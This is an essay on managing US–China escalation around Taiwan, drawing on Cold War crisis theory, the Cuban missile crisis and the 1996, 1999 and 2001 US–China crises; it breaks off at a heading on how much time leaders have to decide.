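# Managing escalation in US–China crises as technology shortens the time to decide

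## What a crisis is and how Cold War theorists said to manage one

Crisis management is how governments try to get through a confrontation without going to war or giving up the interests that brought them into it. The field took shape during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and most of its vocabulary still comes from American scholars of that period. Scholars in the field now worry most about the United States and China, and the most likely place for a crisis between them is Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims as its territory.

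A crisis there could begin with something small. On 1 June 2026 China sent two coast guard ships to patrol east of Taiwan, and in July it replaced them with another pair. These were the first continuous Chinese patrols on that side of the island, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The PRC Normalizes “Law Enforcement” East of Taiwan* (2026). Chinese vessels radioed foreign merchant ships to ask their destinations and crew sizes. Taiwan's coast guard told the ships to ignore the questions, and no ships were boarded, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. But a 2021 Chinese law permits the coast guard to use weapons to defend what Beijing regards as its sovereignty, as gCaptain's *China Expands Patrols of Taiwan’s Pacific Coast, Raising Maritime Tensions* points out.

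Suppose one of these cutters stops a gas tanker bound for Taiwan and puts a party aboard. A Taiwanese patrol ship closes in, somebody fires, and two sailors die. It is three in the afternoon in Taipei and the small hours of the morning in Washington. *The Next Taiwan Crisis Won't Be Like the Last* (Stares and Sacks, 2025), a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes what would probably come next. Chinese missiles can now reach American bases in the region, so American commanders would have a strong incentive to protect their forces at the first sign of danger, before the president had decided whether to intervene. Chinese planners would almost surely see these precautions as the start of an intervention.

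War is not inevitable from that point. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran five war games of a Chinese blockade in which the teams could choose their own level of force. A speaker at CSIS's *Report Launch* said that some teams went to a high level of violence and others found a way to stop short of it.

### Crisis, escalation and stability

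Michael Swaine's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, an August 2026 Quincy Institute manual for American officials, defines a crisis by what leaders perceive. They see a threat to one or more basic interests, feel pressed for time, and think the chance of military conflict (or of grave political and economic damage) has risen. One government can therefore be in a crisis before the other has noticed. Swaine also assumes that neither side is seeking a war. If one is, crisis management no longer applies, and the problem becomes how to end the fighting.

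Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. It can be deliberate, as when Beijing orders the boarding of the tanker to show that it can. It is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory, as when the American commander scatters aircraft to keep them safe. Accidental escalation comes from an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act, such as a nervous gunner firing from the patrol ship. These types call for different remedies. A threat may stop a deliberate step, but it will not calm a nervous gunner, and it may well make an inadvertent step more likely.

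Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains enough by striking first to be tempted to do so. Hermann, writing about US–Soviet relations, defined it in terms of belief, as mutual confidence that both sides still have very strong reasons not to begin a major attack, even under sudden and grave threat. By that definition, a situation could be unstable because a government did not know it was safe from attack.

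### Schelling on risk and on fear

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would ruin the state that made it as well as its enemy. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that a state that would never choose such a war can still credibly create a risk of one. The threat works because the final decision is "not altogether under the threatener's control". When tension rises, forces go on alert, false alarms become more dangerous and subordinates may panic or exceed their orders. An adversary who expects this has reason to hold back, even if he is certain that nobody on the other side wants to fight.

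Schelling's picture of brinkmanship follows from this. He describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery further down, with two climbers roped together on it, rather than a cliff edge where one can stand and coolly decide whether to jump. To raise the risk, a government has to do something that makes everyone a little less sure that events will stay under control; announcing a higher risk is not enough. Rocking a boat is likewise more persuasive than promising to tip it over.

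Deterring an opponent differs from compelling him. A driver can deter another by parking across the road and leaving the other driver to decide whether to collide. Compelling an opponent to give up a position he already holds usually requires starting the punishment and continuing it until he moves. No sane government will start a certain disaster, but it might start a small, continuing risk of one. Schelling's example is a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe for every week that the opponent fails to comply. The cumulative risk is nearly 10 per cent after ten weeks and about 41 per cent after a year, so Schelling requires that the opponent be able to comply quickly. He also warns against learning too much from success, since surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

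Schelling's second idea concerns fear that arises without a threat. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Each would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that he is. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this reasoning could really lead two rational players to attack. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it ought not to, through irrationality or a mistake, and assumed that both sides knew these chances. In this first model, the danger jumps at a threshold instead of rising gradually as the fears feed on each other. Below the threshold, neither side chooses to attack, and only the original risk remains. Once either side's chance crosses it, both attack for certain.

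Real governments do not know these figures, so they cannot use the model to work out how near they are to the threshold. But the model unexpectedly implies that a state may be better off if it visibly reduces its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even pays to improve its enemy's warning system. Schelling compares the two states to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

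### Kahn's ladder

Herman Kahn, who like Schelling had worked at the RAND Corporation, described the stages between a quarrel and all-out nuclear war in *On Escalation* (1965). His escalation ladder has forty-four rungs, from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, up to "spasm war" (The Harvard Crimson, 1965). Six thresholds divide the rungs into seven groups. The first three rungs are diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations. The next group, above what Kahn called the "Don't Rock the Boat" threshold, covers traditional crises, from a confrontation of wills on rung four to dramatic military confrontations on rung nine. Prospect traces the ladder's orderliness to the Cuban missile crisis. Kahn had earlier written as though escalation would probably run out of control, but Cuba suggested that leaders could manage at least its early stages step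 by step.

Kahn offered the ladder as a "scenario generator", in a passage reproduced in the Baloogan Campaign wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, and not as a forecast. It is useful for reminding planners that escalation has stopping places. It also reflects his argument that a side desperate to settle without any risk of harm "is likely to get a very bad bargain", a line quoted by The New York Review of Books.

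The usual complaint about the escalation ladder is that it relies on rational choice at moments when people might not be rational. Arms Control Wonk (2009) makes the same complaint about the whole literature of the period. A more practical problem is that both sides have to recognize the same steps as escalation. Swaine advises Washington and Beijing not to assume that they know each other's limits.

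### When firmness works and when it backfires

Schelling and Kahn both thought that showing resolve could be useful. Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), asked when it calms an adversary and when it frightens him. In what he called the deterrence model, the danger comes from an ambitious state that doubts its opponent's will. Each concession invites the next demand, and the remedy is firmness. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. Each knows that its own preparations are defensive and assumes the other knows this too, so it takes the other's preparations in response as proof of bad intentions. Firmness then makes matters worse, and the remedy is reassurance. Jervis did not think either model was true everywhere. Which one fits depends on what the opponent wants, and a government in a crisis cannot see that.

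The Quincy Institute manual draws on more than fifteen years of simulations and dialogues with Chinese participants, in which each side usually saw itself as restrained and peace-loving and the other as aggressive. This is consistent with a spiral, but it doesn't rule out the deterrence model, because a government that regards Taiwan as its own territory could plan to take the island and still sincerely think itself defensive. Stares and Sacks cite facts that fit the deterrence model better, including Beijing's growing impatience and Xi Jinping's instruction that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, be able to take Taiwan by force by 2027. They add that Xi still prefers unification without war. Basing policy entirely on either model would mean gambling on that preference.

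Glenn Snyder had raised a different problem in a 1965 essay, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror". If neither side can win a nuclear war, and both know it, each may feel free to fight or provoke at lower levels, trusting that the other will not go all the way. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox, because stability at the nuclear level can encourage conflict below it. Snyder saw that one could also argue the opposite, since the fear that a small war might grow could deter it too.

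Whether the lower levels of force are safe to use depends on how a nuclear war would begin. They are fairly safe, and Snyder's paradox applies fully, if a nuclear war could begin only by a leader's considered decision, but not if leaders can slip into one, as Schelling argued. Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) gives reasons to side with Schelling. An ordinary conventional campaign attacks radars, command posts, air defences and submarines to win the conventional fight, but some of these also protect or direct nuclear weapons. In the confusion of war, the side losing them cannot tell whether its enemy is targeting its nuclear deterrent, and it may feel pressed to act while it still can. Posen was writing about NATO and the Soviet Union, but Stares and Sacks report the same worry about early American strikes on Chinese command networks, missile bases and missile submarines.

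### The first week of the Cuban missile crisis

Most of this theory either influenced the handling of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 or drew on it afterwards. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed sites in Cuba that the Soviet Union was secretly preparing for nuclear missiles. President John F. Kennedy saw the pictures on the 16th, and the crisis is usually said to have lasted thirteen days, from then until the 28th.

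Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, at first doubted that missiles in Cuba need cause a crisis. He argued that "a missile is a missile", wherever it stood. His assistant secretary Paul Nitze disagreed, because missiles in Cuba would cut the warning time for bomber bases in the south-eastern United States from fifteen minutes to two or three. Kennedy cared more about the politics. He had publicly promised in September not to tolerate such weapons in Cuba, and he thought that accepting them now would make the world see the balance of power as changed, whatever the effect on the military balance. Alexander George's chapter on Cuba in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, by George, Hall and Simons, covers these arguments in detail.

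Intelligence specialists estimated that the missiles would be ready to fire in about ten days. Kennedy decided to use the time and gathered a small group of advisers, later known as ExCom, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. On Tuesday and Wednesday nearly all of them, including Kennedy, leaned towards a quick "surgical" air strike on the missile sites. Kennedy later doubted that the group would have chosen "as prudently as we finally did" if it had been forced to act within a day.

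They changed their minds largely because of staff work. Planning studies showed that a few sorties would not be enough. The air force would also have to hit airfields, air defences and warhead stores in a massive bombardment, and even then nobody could promise that every missile would be destroyed or that none would be fired first. The chaos afterwards would probably require an invasion. A strike would kill Soviet soldiers, which might force the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to retaliate. Robert Kennedy said that an attack without warning would be "a Pearl Harbor in reverse", but there was no good way to give warning.

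McNamara had meanwhile developed the idea of a naval blockade, which many in the group thought weak. It could stop new missiles from arriving but not remove those already there, and it gave the Soviet crews time to finish their work. The president chose it anyway, as a first step, and announced it on Monday the 22nd.

### What George asked of a crisis manager

In *Presidential Control of Force*, Alexander George (1967) studied the available accounts of these debates and identified seven requirements a military option had to meet before a president could safely use it. He then assessed the air strike and the blockade against them. A dash in the table means he gave no verdict.

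| Requirement | Air strike | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| The president authorises each step and can alter it | – | Met |
| The action shows resolve and fits the stated aim | Failed | Weak or uncertain |
| It will very probably work, with little collateral damage | Failed | – |
| It does not push the opponent to escalate at once | Failed | Weak or uncertain |
| Diplomacy can go with it | Failed | Met |
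| It leaves pauses for the opponent to think and reply | – | Met |
| It does not look like the start of a large war | Failed | Met |

Two further conditions recur in George's account of the Cuban crisis: a limited aim and a way out for the opponent. Kennedy wanted only to get the missiles out, and he refused to use the crisis to overthrow Fidel Castro. Khrushchev could avoid a clash by keeping his ships clear of the blockade, and later he could withdraw the missiles and point to something he had gained.

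Of these conditions, only limiting the aim takes little time, and Kennedy did that early. The rest take hours or days. A president who authorises each step has to hear how the last one went before he orders the next. It took staff studies to discover that the proposed "surgical" strike would not be as limited as the term suggested, and a government in a hurry would have learned this only after carrying it out. Diplomacy required persuading allies and the Organization of American States. A pause gives the opponent time to notice what has happened, work out what it means, debate it internally and send an answer. A government that speeds up its own staff still has to wait for an opponent that moves more slowly.

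George and colleagues observe that even after seven days of hard work, ExCom had no clear idea how a blockade would get the missiles out of Cuba.

### The second week, and what escaped control

The two sides worked out the answer in public, by exchanging threats and offers, while their ships and aircraft operated close to one another. On Saturday 27 October, three incidents showed that neither government fully controlled its forces. Soviet generals in Cuba, unable to reach their commander, ordered an American U-2 shot down without asking Moscow, and the pilot died. Another U-2, on an air-sampling flight near the North Pole, strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the American fighters sent from Alaska to protect it carried nuclear-armed missiles. In the Atlantic, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. Washington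 had told Moscow about this signal, but the crew seems not to have known of it, and the Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Accounts differ on how close its captain came to firing it.

The first two incidents, an unauthorised act and an error of navigation, were accidental escalation or could easily have become it. The depth charges fall under inadvertent escalation, because the destroyer crews meant them as a harmless signal but the submarine crew could take them for an attack. ExCom had agreed beforehand to strike back if the Soviets shot down a U-2, but Kennedy waited when it happened.

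That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and they outlined a bargain. The Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba, and the United States would publicly pledge not to invade the island and quietly withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within months. Khrushchev announced the Soviet withdrawal over the radio the next day. Both governments kept the Turkish part secret, and President Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen acknowledged only in 1989 that it had been an explicit deal. George drew up his seven requirements in 1967, when the public account was that the United States had stood firm and conceded only the pledge on Cuba. With the fuller record, the way out offered to Khrushchev looks more important than it did to George then, and the blockade's pressure looks less sufficient.

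Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had argued for an air strike, did not accept that Kennedy had managed the crisis well. He still maintained in 1969 that only remarkable luck had got the missiles out without a strike. The events of the 27th give some support to his point about luck, but they hardly support a strike, which would have faced the same local commanders and the same nuclear torpedo when people were already dying. They also expose a difficulty in George's advice, because every pause that let Kennedy and Khrushchev think also kept their forces in contact for another day. Each extra day, as Schelling would have expected, brought another chance that somebody far from either capital would make the decision for them.

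## How the Cold War lessons fit the record of US–China crises

The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* counts nine major crises between the United States and China since 1949. Their armies fought each other on a large scale only in Korea. Three of the crises since the Cold War are well documented: the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of two military aircraft off Hainan in 2001. None came as close to war as the Cuban missile crisis, which limits what can be proved from them, but they are still the best evidence of how these two governments behave in a crisis.

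### Missiles and carriers, 1995–96

The Taiwan Strait crisis built up over months. In May 1995 President Bill Clinton, under pressure from Congress, allowed Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, to visit Cornell University, where he had studied. American officials had led Beijing to expect a refusal. The PLA held exercises near Taiwan in July and August, and Washington took little visible notice. In March 1996, as Taiwan prepared for its first direct presidential election, the PLA fired short-range ballistic missiles into the sea near two of the island's ports. Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups, the largest American naval deployment in the Pacific since the Vietnam War.

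The two governments were talking before Clinton decided to send the carriers. On 8 March his national security adviser, Anthony Lake, spent a day with China's visiting deputy foreign minister, Liu Huaqiu. The Chinese scholar Wu (2008), in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States*, gives this kind of contact much of the credit for the outcome. Beijing announced the date, place and nature of each exercise in advance. It also assured Washington privately that the exercises would stay around Pingtan, an island on the Chinese side, amid rumours that the PLA was about to seize an island held by Taiwan.

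The American defence secretary, William Perry, at first wanted the carriers to sail through the Strait. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Pacific Command, Admiral Joseph Prueher, thought this "unnecessarily provocative". Washington told Beijing that the carriers would stay out of the Strait, and they did. American officials also met Taiwan's national security chief in New York, promised support and asked for restraint. Under this pressure, Taiwan postponed a live-fire exercise planned on Matsu, an island near the Chinese coast.

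The crisis faded once the exercises were over and Taiwan had voted, but people still disagree about why. Many outside observers thought the carriers had made Beijing cut its exercises short, while many Chinese insist that the PLA finished everything it had planned, as the Quincy Institute records. The episode gives some support to both of Jervis's models. As the deterrence model would predict, Washington's low profile in 1995 did not prevent the missile firings of 1996, although the Taiwanese election would probably have brought exercises anyway. The aftermath is closer to a spiral, because many in Beijing concluded that China must never again look so weak over Taiwan and stepped up a military build-up that has made the next crisis more dangerous.

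### The embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it was a mistake. Beijing had taken Belgrade's side in the war and was inclined to think the Americans had hit the embassy on purpose. Beijing at first refused to communicate, and it orchestrated attacks on American diplomatic buildings in China.

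In The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part II* (2026), an oral history of the 2001 crisis, the American diplomat Jim Moriarty recalls that Beijing took three days to respond, which he calls "eerily similar" to what happened after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade. Both times, he says, the Chinese waited until their leaders had decided what to do.

Washington also contributed to the delay. When communication began, American officials expressed "regret", which the Quincy Institute regards as a missed chance to calm the crisis early. Tensions began to ease only after Clinton apologised on 10 and 13 May and ordered American missions in China to fly their flags at half-mast, and relations took months to recover. Wu faults both the slow American response and the conspiracy theory that Beijing adopted.

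Nobody expected a war over the embassy. Wu calls such cases "near crises," a term from the political scientist Patrick James. In a near crisis, each side sees a threat to its basic values and limited time to respond, but no increase in the chance of fighting.

### The collision off Hainan, 2001

On 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3, a large propeller aircraft that gathers electronic signals, was flying about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan when a Chinese F-8 fighter flew very close to it and the two collided. The fighter crashed, and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 fell thousands of feet before its crew regained control and landed at a Chinese naval air base on Hainan. China said the EP-3 had turned suddenly into the fighter. The Congressional Research Service concluded in *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) that Wang had apparently misjudged a close pass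 meant to impress or intimidate the Americans.

That report gives the times of many of the events that followed. Two participants give the times of others: Tang (2009), China's foreign minister in 2001, in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States*, and Darryl Johnson, a State Department official, in an interview in *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), from ADST's archive of American diplomats' recollections.

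| Beijing time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 April, 9:07 | The aircraft collide |
| 9:33 | The EP-3 lands on Hainan |
| About 10:00 | The State Department calls Johnson in (9 pm on Saturday in Washington) |
| 15:00 | US Pacific Command announces the collision on its website |
| Evening | Tang hears the news in France, where it is afternoon |
| 19:00 (Johnson) or about 21:00 (Prueher) | American and Chinese officials first meet |
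| About 22:00 | China announces the collision |
| 3 April, about midnight | An American officer sees the crew |
| 11 April, 17:30 | The US ambassador delivers a letter of regret |
| 12 April, morning | The crew leaves China |

Washington therefore knew of the landing within about half an hour, but had nobody to talk to for at least another nine hours. Prueher, who had argued against sending the carriers into the Strait in 1996, was now ambassador in Beijing. He recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I* (2026) that the foreign ministry would not accept his calls. Johnson heard later that most of China's senior leaders had been out of town planting trees that morning, and that the ministry apparently had no 24-hour operations centre. Years later, Chinese participants at a seminar told Admiral Dennis Blair, who had headed Pacific Command during the crisis, that officials "just hadn't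 figured out what to do" after receiving several conflicting reports from Hainan.

The two sides then spent about two days arguing over blame. China demanded an apology and compensation. Prueher, a former naval pilot, replied that a slow EP-3 could hardly have rammed a fighter. President George W. Bush made two public statements demanding the crew and aircraft back, and three American destroyers stayed in the South China Sea. Wu thinks the destroyers, Bush's tone and China's delay in freeing the crew all aggravated the crisis. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the crisis almost spiralled out of control in the first 48 hours (*Talks Nearly Out of Control in Early Hours*, 2001).

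The mood began to change on 4 April, when Secretary of State Colin Powell publicly regretted the pilot's death and Prueher took over the negotiations. Kenneth Lieberthal, a China specialist who had worked in the Clinton White House, had told Prueher that the Chinese would never admit fault and that he should move on. Prueher got Powell's permission to stop arguing about fault and call the event a collision.

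Tang counts eleven rounds of talks between 5 and 10 April and six drafts of an American letter. The fourth draft said that China should release the aircraft by 7 May, and Beijing sent the draft back. The fifth, on the evening of 8 April, dropped the date and used the words "very sorry", and Tang says it "basically met our demands". Johnson says instead that the talks stalled because President Jiang Zemin had left for Latin America, and moved again when he came home on about 9 April. But according to the Congressional Research Service, Jiang was not due back until 17 April, and on Tang's dates the hardest drafting took place while he was away.

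In the final letter, the United States said it was very sorry for the pilot's death and for its aircraft entering Chinese airspace and landing without verbal clearance. It accepted no blame for the collision. Beijing told its own people that the letter was an apology, while Washington told Americans that it was not. Kennedy and Khrushchev had kept the awkward half of their bargain secret. This bargain was entirely public, but its ambiguity served the same purpose as their secrecy, allowing both governments to settle without appearing to back down.

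The collision might have led to a worse crisis. Shane Osborn, who was flying the EP-3, told The Wire China that the pilot of the second Chinese fighter asked for permission to shoot down his aircraft and that controllers refused. Osborn also believes that if he and his crew had died, Americans might have concluded that China had shot them down. The crew survived to explain the accident largely because of flying skill and luck.

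### Which lessons held

Scholars of Cold War crises summarized their advice in rules that overlap heavily with George's requirements. In *Sino-American Crisis Management and the U.S.-Japan Alliance*, Swaine takes eight "rules of prudence" from a list by the political scientist Iain Johnston, compares them with what Washington and Beijing have done, and finds a mixed record.

The lesson of limiting one's aims fits the record best. In 1996 Beijing wanted to hurt Lee at the polls and warn foreigners off, and Washington wanted to show that it was watching. Neither needed to defeat the other. In 2001 the Americans sought the crew's release first and left the aircraft for later; they got it back in pieces that July. China's opening demands included an end to all American surveillance flights along its coast, but it released the crew without getting this, and the flights resumed on 7 May. A Chinese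 maxim from Mao's time, *youli, youli, youjie*, similarly calls for acting on just grounds, to one's advantage and with restraint. Swaine sees its influence in all three crises, though he adds that Chinese leaders have also made sudden, disproportionate moves when they thought their survival or territory was at stake.

The record also supports the rule against ultimatums. The Quincy Institute judges that in every crisis but Korea, leaders on both sides either held back from extreme ultimatums tied to a clear threat of major escalation or set limits that the other side respected. Even mild deadlines did not appear to help in 2001. Bush's public statements that it was "time" to release the crew did not secure their release, and Beijing rejected the draft letter with a date in it, then accepted most of the next draft, the fifth. The letters are limited evidence against deadlines, though, because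 the fifth draft also expressed warmer regret, and Tang cared a great deal about the wording.

Both governments broke the rule against turning a dispute into a matter of principle. Beijing saw the collision as a question of sovereignty and national dignity, while Washington saw an apology as casting doubt on its right to fly there. Negotiators made progress once they followed the rule and stopped trying to settle who was right.

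The value of a direct line between leaders looks more doubtful, because it is of little use if one side's leaders will not talk until they have agreed on what to say. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963 because of the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States and China had one by the end of the 1990s. Swaine reports that in the crises that followed, the Chinese did not answer repeated calls from the White House.

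George's advice to leave the opponent time to think was easy to follow in 1999 and 2001, because waiting did little harm to either side. Kennedy had to act before the missiles in Cuba were ready, but American officials faced no such deadline over Hainan. Twelve hours of silence made them angry and anxious but did not take away any option they badly wanted. The record is therefore encouraging about slow crises but offers almost no evidence about fast ones.

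The record of US–China crises offers just as little evidence that fear of nuclear war makes the two sides cautious. In 1999 and 2001, neither came close enough to fighting for that fear to restrain it. Nuclear weapons did matter in the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s, when Washington threatened to use them against China, which had none. Swaine thinks it very unlikely that President Dwight Eisenhower would have carried out the threats. They almost certainly sped up China's efforts to get the bomb, and this was their main lasting effect. It is reasonable to expect two nuclear powers to frighten each other into caution, as Washington and Moscow did in 1962, but that expectation still comes from the Soviet case.

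### Why the Western Pacific is different

Cuba belonged to neither superpower, so Khrushchev could withdraw his missiles without giving up Soviet territory. In Europe, the two blocs gradually accepted the line between them. Taiwan is different because China claims the island. Swaine writes that territorial integrity is tied to the Communist Party's claim to rule, and the nearest American equivalent is the credibility of US commitments to allies. A limited aim is still possible, such as ending a blockade or freeing a ship, but it is harder to find one that both sides will see as limited, because any outcome near Taiwan may look like a step towards settling who owns it.

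The theatre is also mostly water, where ships and aircraft meet every day with no frontier between them. For decades the closest equivalent was the median line in the Taiwan Strait, which Chinese and Taiwanese forces both respected as a buffer. Sacks writes in *Paint it black*, a 2026 Brookings Institution essay, that China has now "erased" it. China's navy and coast guard keep ships around Taiwan almost continuously, and in January 2026 a Chinese military drone entered Taiwan's territorial airspace for the first time. Crossing the line used to be a signal, but the PLA now does it so routinely that Taiwan can learn very little from it. Pilots and captains have also lost the distance that once gave them room to correct a mistake.

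Blair makes the good counterargument that when military aircraft collide far out at sea, no civilians die, nobody films it on a phone, and the two governments control the information. This leaves them room to settle the matter quietly. The argument would apply less well if the coast guard boarded a gas tanker, because the crew would be civilians and could well have cameras.

American and Soviet ships also harassed each other until their navies agreed on rules in 1972. The United States and China have rules on paper, including a 1998 agreement to consult on maritime safety and a 2014 memorandum on how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. After the 2001 collision, the Americans suggested using the 1998 agreement for the talks, but Beijing chose not to. It suspended meetings under the agreement in 2022. *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict* (Kamphausen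 2023), a collection of studies of the PLA, attributes this reluctance to Beijing's suspicion that safety rules would legitimize American operations near China, which it wants to stop. Despite the rules, a Chinese destroyer nearly hit an American one in the Taiwan Strait in June 2023.

#### Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines

Washington and Moscow could trade away missiles in Turkey without including Turkey in the talks. A US–China bargain would be over Taiwan itself, which has an elected government and its own armed forces. Taiwan has complicated American plans before. In the 1950s its leader, Chiang Kai-shek, stationed large numbers of soldiers on small islands just off the Chinese coast, used the islands for raids on the mainland and often refused to cooperate with Eisenhower. Taiwan listened to Washington about the Matsu exercise in 1996, when it had few ways to strike China, but it now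 has cruise missiles that can hit targets deep inside the mainland.

Taipei and Washington also disagree about how to respond to China's daily pressure short of war. Taiwan's leaders want to show voters that they are defending the island, Sacks notes, while many Americans see this as a distraction from preparing for an invasion. Sacks wants Washington to answer the pressure with new missile deployments, sanctions and export controls. He concedes that this might tempt Taiwan to take more risks, so he would make American help conditional on Taiwan not provoking Beijing. American officials stated the same condition in New York in 1996, though it would be harder to enforce on several allies at once.

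Stares and Sacks argue that the next Taiwan crisis will be unlike the last, largely because more countries would be involved. Earlier crises involved China, Taiwan and the United States. The next would almost certainly also involve Japan, and probably the Philippines. The United States has only two air bases from which fighters can reach Taiwan without refuelling, both on the Japanese island of Okinawa. Under its treaty with Japan, it must ask Tokyo before using Japanese bases for anything but Japan's defence. Beijing could pressure Tokyo by hinting that it cannot guarantee the safety of the roughly 100,000 Japanese citizens in China. If Tokyo tried to bring them home as a precaution, Beijing might see that as preparation for war.

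The Philippines would face a similar choice with weaker defences and 150,000 of its citizens living in Taiwan. Hesitating would not necessarily keep either Japan or the Philippines out of the conflict. Chinese commanders might decide that American forces were bound to use the bases, and strike them before either government had agreed to let the Americans in. Japan is also buying 400 Tomahawk cruise missiles, so it could escalate a crisis even while the United States and China were both showing restraint.

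A crisis could also start elsewhere and spread to Taiwan. Stares and Sacks think the most likely place is the South China Sea, where Chinese and Philippine ships confront each other over disputed reefs. They also note that when war broke out in Korea in 1950, President Harry Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet to the Taiwan Strait within days. China, Taiwan and the Philippines are twelve or thirteen hours ahead of Washington, so in 2001 Prueher's reports usually reached Johnson and Powell at about three in the morning.

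#### Arsenals, trade and memory

China's nuclear arsenal is growing fast but is still much smaller than America's. The Soviet Union was also far behind in 1962, and Kennedy was still afraid. The gap matters more after a crisis than during one. Washington and Moscow signed their main arms agreements once their forces were roughly equal, and a country that is still catching up has less reason to accept limits. A fast-changing arsenal is also harder for an opponent to judge. The Quincy Institute reports a growing belief among Chinese analysts that the United States might use small nuclear weapons in a war.

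Trade is the clearest difference from the Cold War, when the superpowers bought little from each other. In 2001 the United States was China's largest trading partner, China was waiting to join the World Trade Organization, and Beijing wanted to host the 2008 Olympics. Prueher thinks these interests made China's reaction more measured. Dennis Wilder, who ran the CIA's analysis of China, remembers Jiang as eager to finish the trade deal. Wilder's staff saw Chinese censors quickly taking down online calls to attack American diplomatic buildings, and concluded that Beijing was trying to contain the dispute.

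China has since joined the organisation and held its Olympics, so Washington can no longer withhold those favours. The cost of a war remains a strong reason for caution. Stares and Sacks cite one estimate that it would reduce world output by as much as 10 per cent. But trade has also become a weapon in the dispute, and a government that answers a naval patrol with export controls adds a step to the escalation ladder that Kahn's readers would not have expected.

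The United States and China also have not shared a scare like the Cuban missile crisis, after which American and Soviet leaders agreed that they had come too close to war and acted on it. They did learn from the Korean War. In 1950 the United States ignored repeated Chinese warnings not to advance into North Korea, and China entered the war. During the Vietnam War, American officials took similar warnings seriously, and the two governments reached a tacit understanding that the United States would confine its military involvement to South Vietnam and China would keep its troops out of the fighting.

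Nobody now in power took part in that. The two governments disagree about what happened in more recent crises, so they are unlikely to draw the same lessons from them. According to Kamphausen, Beijing still believes that the Americans bombed its embassy on purpose and caused the collision off Hainan.

### Adjust the lessons, or drop the analogy?

Defenders of the Cold War lessons can point out that leaders in both countries have often followed them, sometimes without having read them. The Quincy Institute's 2026 manual still begins its guidelines with direct channels and clear signals, and adds warnings specific to the two governments, such as that American officials may misread a slow Chinese reply. Some Chinese scholars think that Beijing's maxim of restraint makes its behaviour fairly predictable. On this view, the principles are sound, but officials have to learn how the other government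 works before they apply them.

Wu took the opposite view in 2008. He called the earlier confrontations "less relevant" because China and the United States had been chief antagonists at the time, with a high chance of war, whereas after the Cold War they both competed and cooperated. By his reasoning, the crises of the 1950s and 1960s have become more relevant again as the relationship has grown more hostile, and the milder crises of 1999 and 2001 have become less so.

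Kamphausen has a more fundamental objection to American crisis management, which assumes that both sides want to return to the situation before the crisis. His collection finds that Beijing probably sees a crisis as a chance to change the situation in its favour, and may be more comfortable with tension than Washington is. A volume from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes a milder difference, reporting that many Chinese scholars do not see a crisis as always a distinct and urgent event and accept that it may sometimes bring gains. If Beijing does see crises this way, an American pause meant to give it time to reconsider could instead give it time to make its gains permanent.

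The evidence for this is uneven. Kamphausen cites only one article for the claim that Chinese scholars see escalation as often the only way to resolve a crisis, and in the 2001 crisis Beijing was plainly looking for a way out. The erased median line in the Taiwan Strait is better evidence. The PLA crossed it more often after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and the old buffer was never restored. But escalation may suit Beijing only at low levels of force, not when American ships are in the way, and Kamphausen says that Beijing usually tries to exploit a crisis without starting a war.

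A government can follow some of the Cold War advice whatever the other side thinks of crisis management. It can limit its own aims, avoid deadlines and keep its carriers out of the Strait. Hotlines, rules for encounters at sea and agreed limits on targets need the other side's cooperation, and these measures have worked worst with China. Stares and Sacks expect any informal limits to collapse early in a war over Taiwan. They nevertheless propose a peacetime bargain in which China would respect the median line again and move some missiles back from the coast, while the United States would withdraw some of its long-range weapons from the region. They admit that Beijing might refuse, but think Washington would at least learn something about Beijing's plans from a refusal.

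Blair and Wilder, who both lived through the 2001 crisis, disagree about how a repeat would go. Blair expects much the same reaction, because he cannot see how either side would gain by escalating. Wilder thinks it would be "a lot worse", because trust has fallen and Chinese leaders still do not take calls in a crisis, as President Joe Biden found during the balloon incident of 2023. Blair may well be right about a single collision far from Taiwan. But another ten or twelve hours of silence would be much harder to tolerate near the island, with American aircraft dispersing from their bases and Chinese missile units watching them.

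## How to work out how much time leaders have

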